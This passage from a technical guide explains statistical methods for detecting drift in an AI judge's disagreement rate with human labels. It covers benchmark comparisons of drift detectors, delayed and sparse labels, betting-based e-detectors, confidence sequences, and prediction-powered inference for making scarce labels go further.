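| HDDM-W | 54% | 81% | 9% |
| SEED | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 58% | 54% | 23% |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, did best overall, though more than three-quarters of their alarms were false. DDM and HDDM-W appear to detect gradual drift well, but more than 90% of their alarms were false. An alarm counted as correct if it came during the transition or within a set time afterwards. This period was twice as long for gradual drift as for sudden drift, so a detector that raised alarms constantly had a good chance of raising one within it.

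The settings Cerqueira and colleagues tried don't support their broad conclusion that Page-Hinkley is ineffective whatever its settings. Their lowest threshold was 30, while a threshold of 7.5 would match the CUSUM in the running example. They also varied a fading factor, which in common implementations multiplies the old score before each new item. With a factor of 0.99, a ten-point rise would bring the expected score to only about 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Only one of the six factors they tried would let the expected score reach 30 after such a rise.

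Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets. They also found gradual drift harder to detect than sudden drift. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, they compared three detectors using three different classifiers to produce the errors:

| Detector | Mean delay when detected | Drifts missed | Mean gap between false alarms |
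|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 405–603 items | 20–40% | 4,365–9,728 items |
| CUSUM | 841–2,858 items | 30–60% | 28,891–91,195 items |
| DDM | 358–2,689 items | 40–80% | 1,408–238,456 items |

ADWIN generally detected drift faster than the CUSUM here but raised more false alarms, so the difference partly reflects their default settings. DDM's results are the most worrying for anyone planning a monitor, because the interval between its false alarms varied by a factor of about 170 depending on which classifier produced the errors.

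The classifiers in these benchmarks usually keep learning, so their error rate can recover before a detector has enough evidence of a change. In a study by Minato and colleagues using simulated financial data, Page-Hinkley detected none of 1,080 changes when the classifier adapted quickly, but 913 when a similar classifier had no mechanism for adapting to drift. A judge with fixed weights doesn't recover by itself, so the benchmarks may underestimate how often these detectors would catch lasting drift. However, the financial streams had no errors before the change, which made detection easier than it would be from a 15% baseline error rate.

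### Sparse and delayed labels

These methods normally assume that every item receives a label before the next prediction is made. Ross and colleagues describe this as the usual assumption in their field, and Cerqueira and colleagues list it as a limitation of their own tests. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) argue that this assumption rules out detectors such as DDM, EDDM and ADWIN in most real deployments, because nobody would need the model's predictions if the correct labels were available.

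A judge falls between these cases, because a detector can run on the random sample that humans label. The calculations still hold, but detection takes longer. In the test by Iovine and colleagues, ADWIN took 405 to 603 items to detect drift. A busy website would produce that many in seconds, but collecting them at 50 labels a week would take 8 to 12 weeks.

The comparisons by Cerqueira, Iovine and their colleagues don't include sparse labels. The datasets Cerqueira and colleagues used had between 8,563 and 100,000 labelled items, while the team in the running example collects 2,600 labels a year. Sparse labels also make drift appear more sudden in the detector's input, because a transition that spans two million judged items may cover only 1,000 labels, even though it takes just as long in calendar time.

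In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested how delayed labels affect a new monitor that compares recent data with a reference sample. Delaying the labels by 1,000 and 2,000 items raised the detection delay from 1,300 items to 2,300 and 3,300 respectively, and there were still no false alarms. Oda did not repeat this test with DDM, ADWIN or the other standard detectors, but a fixed delay should affect them in the same way, since they would receive the same sequence of labels later.

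Monitoring can become useless when labels arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when a classifier's precision fell more than 5% below its baseline. With immediate labels, the alarm came soon after the decline began. A one-week wait for labels delayed the alarm by several time steps of 1.7 days each. With waits of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes according to the paper, the rule raised no alarm during the simulation. Human reviewers can usually grade a judge's items within days, so a team can avoid most of this delay by labelling a few items every day instead of saving them for a monthly review.

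### Which detectors control false alarms?

Gama and colleagues designed DDM to trigger automatic retraining. A false alarm does little harm in that setting, and they mainly measured whether retraining reduced errors. Their main evidence on false alarms was that DDM raised none on one dataset they expected to be stable. Cobb and Van Looveren note that modern models are harder to retrain, so teams need to decide in advance how many false alarms they can tolerate. Teams monitoring an AI judge need to make the same decision if each alarm leads to a manual investigation.

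Ross and colleagues illustrate the problem with a detector that raises five alarms in 500 observations. If it normally gives a false alarm every 100 observations, all five may be false. If it gives one every 5,000, most are probably real. Without knowing the false-alarm rate, a team can't interpret the alarms. The detectors differ in how much control they offer:

| Detector | Control over false alarms |
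|---|---|
| DDM | A three-standard-error rule, with no set average run length |
| EDDM | A fixed 90% ratio, with no set average run length |
| Page-Hinkley | None by default, but a team with a fixed baseline can set λ as for a CUSUM |
| HDDM | A limit on the chance of error in each test |
| ADWIN | A limit on the chance of a false cut at each step |
| ECDD | A chosen average run length |

ADWIN's limit is a poor guide to how often it would raise false alarms. With δ = 0.002, the limit is one false alarm in every 500 labels, or about one every ten weeks. The actual rate for a stable judge would be far lower, because ADWIN requires such a large gap. Cobb and Van Looveren found the same problem in detectors that rely on similar bounds. Those detectors were so conservative that their false-alarm rates were orders of magnitude below the limit and they missed changes.

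ECDD gives the most direct control over false alarms, but its published formulas cover average run lengths of only 100, 400 and 1,000 observations. In the running example, even 1,000 labels cover just 20 weeks. The formula for 1,000 also appears to contain an error. Rarer false alarms require a higher alarm limit, but at a disagreement rate of 15% this formula gives a limit of 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 for a run length of 400. A team would have to calculate its own limit by simulation. Another option is a change-point model. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) uses one to monitor a classifier's confidence. The model tests every possible split of the data with thresholds that rise over time, which keeps the false-alarm probability the same at each step.

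Oda's tests of standard detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 items, with ten runs of each type, confirm that default settings can't be trusted. DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs without drift. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on drift-free streams, and found none for DDM or EDDM. Page-Hinkley gave no false alarms only with a threshold that missed every change in one of the streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in that stream. Requiring no false alarms is very strict, and Oda was comparing these detectors with a new method of his own.

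An earlier comparison, *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), instead found DDM among the detectors with the fewest false alarms. EDDM had the shortest delay in that study but raised so many alarms that its precision was 0%. The disagreement over DDM is consistent with the results of Iovine and colleagues, in which DDM's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the classifier.

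Calibrating a detector avoids relying on unreliable defaults. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN to quality scores for a language model's replies. For each detector, it chooses the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms below a set rate on streams without drift. The team in the running example could do this by simulating thousands of two-year streams in which each label has a 15% chance of being a disagreement, then adjusting the detector until false alarms are as rare as it wants. The team should repeat the simulation at 17.5%, because the true baseline may be higher than its estimate.

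## Monitors that stay valid under constant checking

Simulation gives a detector the right false-alarm rate only if the simulated labels behave like the real ones. Statisticians have developed monitors with proven limits on false alarms. These limits require few assumptions about the data and, unlike those of ordinary statistical tests, hold however often a team checks the results.

Suppose the team tests each week's new labels at the usual 5% level. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a Python library for evaluating AI systems, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in t such tests as 1 − (1 − α)<sup>t</sup>, where α is each test's chance of a false alarm. With α = 5% and 52 weekly tests, the chance is 93%.

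Testing all the labels collected so far doesn't solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated yes/no data and computed an ordinary lower confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. The limit had the intended error rate at any sample size they fixed in advance. But when they recomputed it after every observation, the share of runs with at least one error quickly rose above 10%. Repeated checking also caused the rolling-window test's false alarms in Li's experiment.

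The usual correction is to divide the 5% among all the tests. With 52 weekly tests, each gets about 0.1%, and the team would need 17 disagreements out of 50 to raise an alarm. If the disagreement rate jumped to 25%, an alarm would take ten weeks on average, and the 5% limit would cover only one year. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried such corrections on accumulating data and found them much too cautious, because they don't account for how much successive tests overlap.

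### Betting against "no drift"

A better method treats monitoring as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each label that the judge and the human will disagree. The odds are fair for a disagreement rate of 15%, so a $1 stake returns $6.67 after a disagreement and nothing after an agreement. If the gambler always stakes 11.8% of his money, a disagreement multiplies his wealth by 1.67 and an agreement multiplies it by 0.88. The ten labels from the CUSUM example would give:

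| Labels | Verdicts | Multiplier | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | 0.88 | $0.88 |
| 2 | disagree | 1.67 | $1.47 |
| 3–7 | five agreements | 0.88 each | $0.79 |
| 8–9 | two disagreements | 1.67 each | $2.18 |
| 10 | agree | 0.88 | $1.93 |

At baseline, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.67 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If he becomes rich anyway, that is evidence that the disagreement rate is above 15%.

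Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the wealth after t labels as

W<sub>t</sub> = (1 + λ<sub>1</sub>(z<sub>1</sub> − ε)) × … × (1 + λ<sub>t</sub>(z<sub>t</sub> − ε))

where z is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, ε is the highest acceptable rate, and λ is the size of the bet. In the table, ε is 0.15 and λ is 0.78. The gambler can change λ as often as he likes, provided that he chooses each bet before seeing the label.

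Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how lucky the gambler can be. If there is no drift, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(W<sub>t</sub> ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ

A team that raises an alarm when the gambler reaches $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every label forever. This is because every bet is fair, so a gambler who stops as soon as he has $20 can't end with more than $1 on average. If he reached $20 more than 5% of the time, his average would be more than $1.

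The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when there is no drift, whatever stopping rule is used. This bound holds as long as the chance of a disagreement, given everything that came before, never exceeds 15%. The labels don't have to be independent, and the disagreement rate can vary below that limit.

### Why the CUSUM's steps are the best bet

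Every bet amounts to a guess about the new disagreement rate. A gambler who guesses q multiplies his wealth by q/0.15 after a disagreement and by (1 − q)/0.85 after an agreement. If the true rate is p, the logarithm of his wealth grows on average by

p ln(q/0.15) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/0.85)

per label. The derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = p. The fastest-growing bet is therefore the likelihood ratio for the true rate. For a rise to 25%, the logarithms of its multipliers are the CUSUM's two steps, +0.511 and −0.125.

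The logarithm matters because winnings multiply. A gambler who maximised his expected wealth would stake everything on each disagreement, and the first agreement would ruin him. Smaller overbets can also lose money. If he bets on a rise to 40% and the rate rises only to 25%, his log wealth falls by about 0.016 per label on average, so he loses money even though the judge has drifted. When the size of the drift is unknown, a team can split the starting dollar among several gamblers with different guesses, and Ville's inequality still applies to their total.

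The CUSUM differs from the gambler's wealth in one respect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as

M<sub>n</sub> = L<sub>n</sub> × max(M<sub>n−1</sub>, 1)

where L<sub>n</sub> is the likelihood ratio for the latest label. Whenever the gambler has less than $1, somebody tops him up to $1 before the next bet. Ville's inequality doesn't allow for this free money. A CUSUM threshold of 4.8 corresponds to about $120, which an ordinary gambler would have less than a 1% chance of ever reaching at baseline. With the top-ups, he gets there every two years on average.

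### Confidence sequences and risk monitoring

Betting can also produce an estimate of the disagreement rate. The team runs a separate gambler against every possible rate and rules out a rate when its gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. The remaining rates form an interval at each step, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the series contains the true rate. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this method to decide when a language model's test score is precise enough to stop collecting labels.

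These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. Under a formula for normally distributed data in Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, they are about twice as wide as an ordinary 95% interval after 500 observations.

If the true rate is constant, the team can narrow the estimate by keeping only the values that lie in every interval so far. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) notes that this overlap may become empty. Some practitioners then discard the old data and start again, reasoning that they no longer describe the current rate.

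Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to monitor a model's risk, meaning its average loss. For a judge, the loss can be 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. Their monitor has three steps:

1. Before launch, compute an upper confidence limit for the baseline risk and add a tolerance for harmless increases.
2. After each label or batch, compute a lower limit for the average risk since launch, using a confidence sequence.
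3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit is above the baseline limit plus the tolerance.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound accounts for uncertainty in the baseline, which the CUSUM's calculations leave out. It also holds when labels arrive late or in batches and when the risk varies over time.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted digits in batches of 50. They wanted an alarm only if the error rate rose by ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tested, only shifting the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although shifted digits would probably give people the least trouble.

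Choosing the tolerance takes care when the baseline sample is small. If the team in the running example found 30 disagreements in 200 labels, the upper limit for the baseline would be about 21%. With a tolerance of five points, the monitor would raise an alarm only on evidence of a rate above 26%, so it would be unlikely ever to detect a rise to 25%. With 1,000 baseline labels at the same disagreement rate, the upper limit would be about 17.4%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds model predictions to this monitor to make up for scarce labels.

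### Two promises about false alarms

The gambler and the risk monitor both limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a much stricter guarantee than the CUSUM's long average time between false alarms. With a 5% limit, at least 95% of drift-free streams never trigger an alarm, so the monitor's average run length on such streams is infinite.

A monitor can have a long average run length and still carry a high risk of early false alarms, as Ramdas (2026) explains in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*. In an extreme case, a monitor could have an average run length of two years because it raises a false alarm on its first label half the time and otherwise runs for four years before raising one.

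The CUSUM's head start is a more realistic case. In the running example, it creates roughly a 6% chance of a false alarm in the first few weeks, before the score has returned to zero, but this barely lowers the average run length.

### How healthy labels delay an alarm

Limiting the chance of any false alarm can make detection very slow. At baseline, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by 0.0298 per label, as the CUSUM's score would without its floor. After 500 healthy labels, he typically has about one three-millionth of a dollar left. If the disagreement rate then jumps to 25%, his log wealth rises by 0.0338 per label, so he needs about 440 labels to get back to $1 and about 90 more to reach $20. Those 530 or so labels take almost 11 weeks, compared with 2.4 weeks for the CUSUM.

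The delay grows in proportion to the healthy period. After 2,000 healthy labels, it would be about 1,850 labels, or 37 weeks. A gambler who based his bets on the average of all past labels would bet very little while the judge was healthy, so he would lose less. But after the jump, those healthy labels would hold the average down and keep his bets too small.

The risk monitor has a similar problem because it tests the average risk since launch. After 40 healthy weeks, a ten-point rise takes another 40 weeks to lift that average by five points:

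(40 × 15% + 40 × 25%) / 80 = 20%

Even with no tolerance, the monitor needs a rise of about 4.8 points. With 1,000 baseline labels, the baseline's upper limit is 2.4 points above its estimate. The formula for normally distributed data would put the lower limit for the running average about another 2.4 points below its own estimate.

GLIDE gives the same warning about long stable periods and suggests averaging only the most recent batches. This makes the monitor more sensitive, but each new window adds another chance of error, and a single confidence sequence doesn't cover them all. Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead of the running average, so they don't have to wait for an average to rise. But their monitor would still lose wealth during a healthy period if its bets were fixed.

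### Starting a new test at every label

Lorden's 1971 paper also showed how to avoid this delay. The team starts a new test at every label and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that starts just after the change uses no labels from before it, so earlier good results can't offset the evidence of drift. If each test has at most a probability α of ever raising a false alarm, the procedure's average run length is at least 1/α.

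Shin and colleagues extend this idea to e-processes. In their preferred version, a new gambler arrives with $1 before every label, and the team monitors the gamblers' total wealth. If they all make the same bet, the team only has to remember the previous total:

M<sub>n</sub> = L<sub>n</sub> × (M<sub>n−1</sub> + 1)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which dates from the 1960s. The ten gamblers brought $10 in total, and after the ten labels in the betting table they would have $17.47 between them.

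At baseline, the expected total is at most what the gamblers have brought, which is $1 per label. This holds for any stopping rule, and Shin and colleagues call any process with this property an e-detector. If the team raises an alarm when the total reaches b dollars, the gamblers must have brought at least b dollars on average by then, so the average run length is at least b labels.

The team would set b at 5,200 to get a false alarm no more than once every two years. This guarantee is much tighter than the similar rule for the CUSUM. The true average run length is about 6,300 labels, because the total overshoots the threshold by about 21% on average. The mean delay after a rise to 25% is about 140 labels. A CUSUM with the same threshold in dollars would take about 230, because it tracks only the richest gambler. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the total unless the team knows enough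 about the baseline to calculate an exact CUSUM threshold.

Ramdas shows that e-detectors also limit early false alarms. The chance of a false alarm within the first t labels is at most t/b, so with b = 5,200 it is at most 3.8% in the first four weeks. A team can use this bound to choose b based on how long it expects to keep a judge. Setting b at 104,000 limits the chance of a false alarm over two years to 5% and raises the mean delay only to about 225 labels.

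A 5% limit over all future time is also possible. Shin and colleagues note that the gamblers' starting money must then add up to no more than $1 in total, so later gamblers have to start with less. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, divide the error allowance in the same way, giving the nth test a share of 6/(π²n²). These shares add up to exactly 1. The table below applies them to the running example, with one new gambler a week and an alarm at $20. The delays are means for a jump to 25%:

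| Monitor | Promise | Delay after 10 healthy weeks | Delay after 40 healthy weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler, fixed bets | At most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 530 labels | 1,850 labels |
| New gambler each week, shrinking stakes | At most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | up to 250 labels | up to 330 labels |
| Total of all gamblers, b = 104,000 | At most 5% chance of a false alarm in two years | about 225 labels | about 225 labels |
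| Total of all gamblers, b = 5,200 | At least two years between false alarms on average | about 140 labels | about 140 labels |
| CUSUM, exact threshold | About two years between false alarms on average | 121 labels | 121 labels |

With shrinking stakes, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, reaching about 380 labels after two years. This is far shorter than with a single gambler, but still longer than with a limit that covers only the two years. Most teams replace their judges eventually, so they would gain little from protection against false alarms in the distant future.

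If the labels are independent and the baseline is known, the exact CUSUM is still the fastest monitor in the table. E-detectors are more useful when the team can't calculate an exact threshold, for example because the baseline varies from week to week or the judge gives marks on a scale.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's winning and losing margins from 2010 to 2018. The margins didn't fit a simple distribution, and their average and spread varied between seasons. They assumed only that the average margin was −1 or worse before any improvement and that no margin would exceed 80 points. Their e-detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games, found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The same method could monitor the gap between judge and human marks, since the marking scale limits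 how large the gap can be. Li uses betting to monitor this kind of gap.

An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the team can watch for rises to 20%, 25% and 35% at once without changing b. If only the detector set for 25% grows, it must reach three times the threshold, which adds about 32 labels, the same as running three CUSUMs.

An e-detector still needs a good baseline estimate. If the true baseline is 17.5%, bets at the odds for 15% are profitable even without drift, and the guarantee fails. The team could set the baseline at 17.4%, the upper limit from 1,000 baseline labels, but a rise to 25% would then give only about half as much evidence per label.

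### When the baseline is unknown

Backward confidence sequences can detect a change without a baseline estimate. In Shekhar and Ramdas's method, one confidence sequence runs forward from the first label. At every new label, the team builds another that runs backward from that label. If the rate has changed, the forward sequence will settle around the old rate and the backward one around the new rate. The monitor raises an alarm when the two sequences no longer overlap.

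If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. Shekhar and Ramdas also considered using the forward sequence alone and raising an alarm when its intervals no longer have a value in common. The chance of ever raising a false alarm would then be at most α, but the delay would grow roughly with the square root of the time before the change. With backward sequences, the bound on the mean delay doesn't keep growing, provided that enough labels arrive before the change to establish the old rate. A one-sided version detects only increases in risk.

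Reversing the order of the labels generally requires them to be independent. Shekhar and Ramdas's later paper removes this restriction by starting a new forward sequence at every label and raising an alarm when no single rate fits all the sequences. It also raises the guaranteed average run length to 1/α, about twice the earlier guarantee, with the same limit on the delay. If the baseline is known, the method becomes Lorden's procedure, which raises an alarm when any of the sequences rules out the baseline.

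These methods need many more labels than the running example provides. If we apply the formula for normally distributed data to the judge's labels and guarantee an average run length of two years, the backward method would need roughly 1,200 labels to detect a ten-point jump after 40 healthy weeks. Collecting those labels would take about 24 weeks, while an e-detector with a known baseline would detect the jump in less than three. After only ten healthy weeks, the old rate would still be so uncertain that detection could take years. A team that has measured its judge's baseline should therefore use that baseline.

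Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is even harder without a baseline. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that the mean delay is infinite in this case. A steady disagreement rate of 25% could be normal for some judge, so the monitor must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on such a stream. After a rise from 15% to 25%, the new labels look the same as that stream, so the monitor always has some chance of never detecting the change. Saha and Ramdas also show that the delay is short with high probability, but their upper bound on the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

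## Adding model predictions to scarce human labels

All the monitors so far use only the items that humans label. In the running example, that is 50 items a week, even if the judge scores 100,000. Prediction-powered inference also uses some of the unlabeled items. A second model, the predictor, predicts the verdict a human would give on each of them, and the human labels correct the predictor's average error.

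In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method and extended it to many kinds of statistics. They point out that for a simple average, it is the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used.

### Correcting the predictor

Suppose the predictor is a second AI judge. Whenever its verdict differs from the first judge's, the team counts a predicted disagreement. Each week, the team would then:

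1. Run the second judge on a large random sample of unlabelled items. Say the two judges differ on 30% of them.
2. Run it on the 50 human-labelled items as well. Say the judges differ on 13 of these (26%), while the humans disagree with the first judge on 10 (20%). The predictor's figure is six points too high.
3. Subtract this error from the first figure, which gives an estimated disagreement rate of 30% − 6% = 24%.

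The judges differed on fewer of the labelled items than of the unlabelled ones, so the labelled sample probably contained too many easy items. The human figure of 20% is therefore likely to be too low, and the method raises it. In symbols, the estimate is

ȳ + λ(f̄<sub>unlabelled</sub> − f̄<sub>labelled</sub>)

where ȳ is the disagreement rate on the labelled items, each f̄ is a rate of predicted disagreement, and λ is the weight given to the predictor. The original method sets λ to 1. *PPI++* (2023) lets the weight vary, so that a team can rely less on a weak predictor. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives an estimate of 22%, and a weight of zero ignores the predictor.

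If the team picks the labelled items at random, the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictor is, because the two f̄ terms have the same expected value and their difference is zero on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed weight, even if the predictor is biased.

It also holds if the predictor drifts. Suppose an update makes the second judge stricter and raises its rate of disagreement with the first judge by ten percentage points. Both f̄ terms rise by ten points on average, and the increase cancels out. But the same version of the predictor must score both sets of items, and both sets must come from the same period. A team that corrected this week's predictions with last month's error would lose this protection. A team also shouldn't train the predictor on the labels it uses for the correction, although it can train on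 labels from earlier weeks.

### How many labels the predictor saves

A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise. With n labels and a very large number of unlabelled items, the variance of the estimate is

(σ<sub>y</sub>² + λ²σ<sub>f</sub>² − 2λσ<sub>fy</sub>) / n

where σ<sub>y</sub>² and σ<sub>f</sub>² are the variances of the true and predicted disagreements and σ<sub>fy</sub> is their covariance. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, σ<sub>fy</sub>/σ<sub>f</sub>². Substituting this weight back into the formula leaves

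σ<sub>y</sub>²(1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true disagreement. The variance falls by the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels:

| Correlation | Labels needed to match 50 without a predictor | What 50 labels are worth with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 67 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 263 |

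A high correlation is hard to achieve because the predictor has to identify the items on which the judge is wrong. If two judges each disagree with humans on 15% of items and their errors are independent, the correlation between predicted and true disagreement is 0.57, which saves about a third of the labels. If they share half their errors, the correlation falls to 0.41 and the saving to 17%. Models trained on similar data may share more than half.

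The saving also depends on the weight. With independent errors, the judges differ on 25.5% of items, often because the second judge is wrong. At a weight of 1, the estimate would have 9% more variance than one based on labels alone. The saving of a third requires a weight of about 0.47.

Early results in language evaluation were modest. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) used the same idea to combine human ratings with automatic scores. In its examples, adding the automatic scores improved precision as much as collecting 3% to 16% more human ratings would have. Today's models are much better predictors than the word-matching scores of 2018, but a good judge's mistakes are harder to predict than the quality of a summary.

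The predictor needs to score only some of the unlabelled items. With n labels, N scored unlabelled items and a correlation of ρ, the fraction of labels saved is ρ²/(1 + n/N). For 50 labels and a correlation of 0.5, scoring 1,000 unlabelled items saves 23.8% of the labels, and scoring an unlimited number would save 25%. At Li's price for a strong judge, scoring those 1,000 items and the labelled ones costs less than $2 a week. Scoring all 100,000 would cost almost 100 times as much for almost no extra benefit.

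### Effect on detection delay

To use the predictions in a CUSUM, the team can replace each label y with y − λ(f − f̄<sub>unlabelled</sub>), where f is the prediction for that item. The adjusted labels are no longer just zeros and ones, so the team would use a CUSUM designed for measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean detection delay after a jump to 25% falls from 2.4 weeks to about 1.9.

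The delay in detecting the slow climb falls less because it depends on the cube root of the variance. Reducing the variance by a quarter shortens the delay by only 9%, from 14.5 weeks to about 13 for the monitor that is given the slope.

The predictor can also cause false alarms, even though the estimate stays unbiased. Suppose the team sets its CUSUM threshold when the correlation is 0.5 and the weight is 0.5, and the predictor later becomes useless. If predicted disagreements are as variable as true ones, the variance of the adjusted labels rises by two-thirds. False alarms would then come roughly every four months instead of every two years. The team should check the correlation regularly and lower the weight if the correlation falls.

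### Estimating the weight from few labels

The best weight depends on the covariance between predictions and human labels, which the team has to estimate. *PPI++* proves that its estimated weight never makes the estimate less precise than using labels alone, but only in the limit of many labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a small sample, errors in the estimated weight add variance. If the correlation between predictions and labels is low, these errors add more variance than the predictions remove.

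When the team uses the same labels to set the weight and compute the estimate, and the data are normally distributed, the predictor helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.14 with 50 labels and 0.24 with 20. For other kinds of data, reusing the labels introduces a small bias, and it also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone.

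Splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight for the other removes the bias, but it also raises the minimum correlation to 0.21 with 50 labels and 0.35 with 20. With 50 labels, a correlation of 0.5 would then save about 20% of them instead of 25%. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) finds the same problem and recommends ridge regression, which makes the estimated weight less variable.

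A simpler solution for a continuing monitor is to set each week's weight using labels from earlier weeks. In the running example, ten weeks provide 500 such labels. The weight is then fixed before the new labels arrive, so the estimate stays unbiased.

### What published monitors predict

Most published monitors of this kind watch the system that a judge grades, and use the judge as the predictor. To monitor the judge itself, a team has to change the roles:

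| Monitor | What it watches | Trusted label | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE's tutorial | How often a customer assistant makes things up | Human review | An AI judge |
| Zhang and colleagues' language-model test | A model's error rate on exam-style questions | The correct answer | Another language model |
| Li's main monitor | The quality of a product's outputs | A strong AI judge | A cheaper AI judge |
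| Csillag and colleagues' test | A forest classifier's error rate | The true type of forest cover | A model that predicts the classifier's errors |
| A monitor for a judge | The judge's disagreement rate | A human label | A model that predicts the disagreements |

The judge's own verdicts can't serve as the predictions in the last row, because using each verdict as the predicted human label would always give a predicted disagreement rate of zero. If the judge also outputs confidence scores, those could be of some use, because they may be lower when its verdict is wrong.

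A model that predicts the human verdict is probably better than one trained to recognise the current judge's mistakes. If the judge changes, the team can compare the same predictions with the new judge's verdicts. Predictions from a model trained on the old judge's mistakes might not correlate with the new judge's errors, and the team would lose the extra precision just when it needed it.

None of these studies tests a predictor of an AI judge's disagreements with humans. The forest-cover test is the closest. It has the right structure but monitors an ordinary classifier. Li monitors a judge against human labels, but the part that does this uses no predictor. Li knows of no earlier e-process for detecting drift in a judge. The same mathematics applies to judges, but it is still unknown how well a second model can predict a good judge's errors, and so how many labels it would save.

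Li also tested the main monitor in a simulation where quality fell in only one topic, on a measure where the cheap judge didn't detect the decline. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. Averaging across topics had diluted the signal, and predictions couldn't restore it because they only reduce sampling noise. Monitoring each topic separately did detect the decline.

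### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Zhang and colleagues add predictions to Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor, which compares the average risk since launch with a limit. Each step provides a few labelled items and more unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues use both to make a prediction-powered estimate of the current risk, which replaces the estimate from labels alone. The rest of the monitor is unchanged.

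The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level, however good or bad the predictor is. The proof requires the weight at each step to depend only on earlier data. Zhang and colleagues estimate this weight from the previous 60 steps. In their tests, shorter windows worked better for sudden changes and longer ones for gradual changes.

Their language-model test monitors Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions on medicine, common sense and other subjects. Each step provides one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, the stream includes harder questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 for the version that used only labels.

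The delay after the risk passed the limit fell from about 250 labels to 220, or 12%. That is a fairly small gain, and Zhang and colleagues also gave the monitor a generous allowance for false alarms, up to a 25% chance of ever raising one in most of the experiments.

Stronger predictors helped more. The next table gives the average step at which the alarm came, with the weight either fixed at 1 or estimated from recent data:

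| Predictor | Weight fixed at 1 | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 and an estimated weight, the delay after the limit was about 170 labels, roughly a third shorter than with labels alone. The weakest predictor gave almost no benefit at a weight of 1. In a separate image test, an inaccurate predictor with a fixed weight could make the monitor slower than using labels alone. With an estimated weight, the monitor did about as well as with labels alone.

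The image tests monitored a classifier as its input images became noisier. The risk passed the limit at step 600. With a stronger classifier as the predictor, the alarm came at around step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone. In another version, the predictor was the monitored classifier's own confidence, and the alarm came at around 760 instead of 790. This second result gives some support to using a judge's confidence in the same way.

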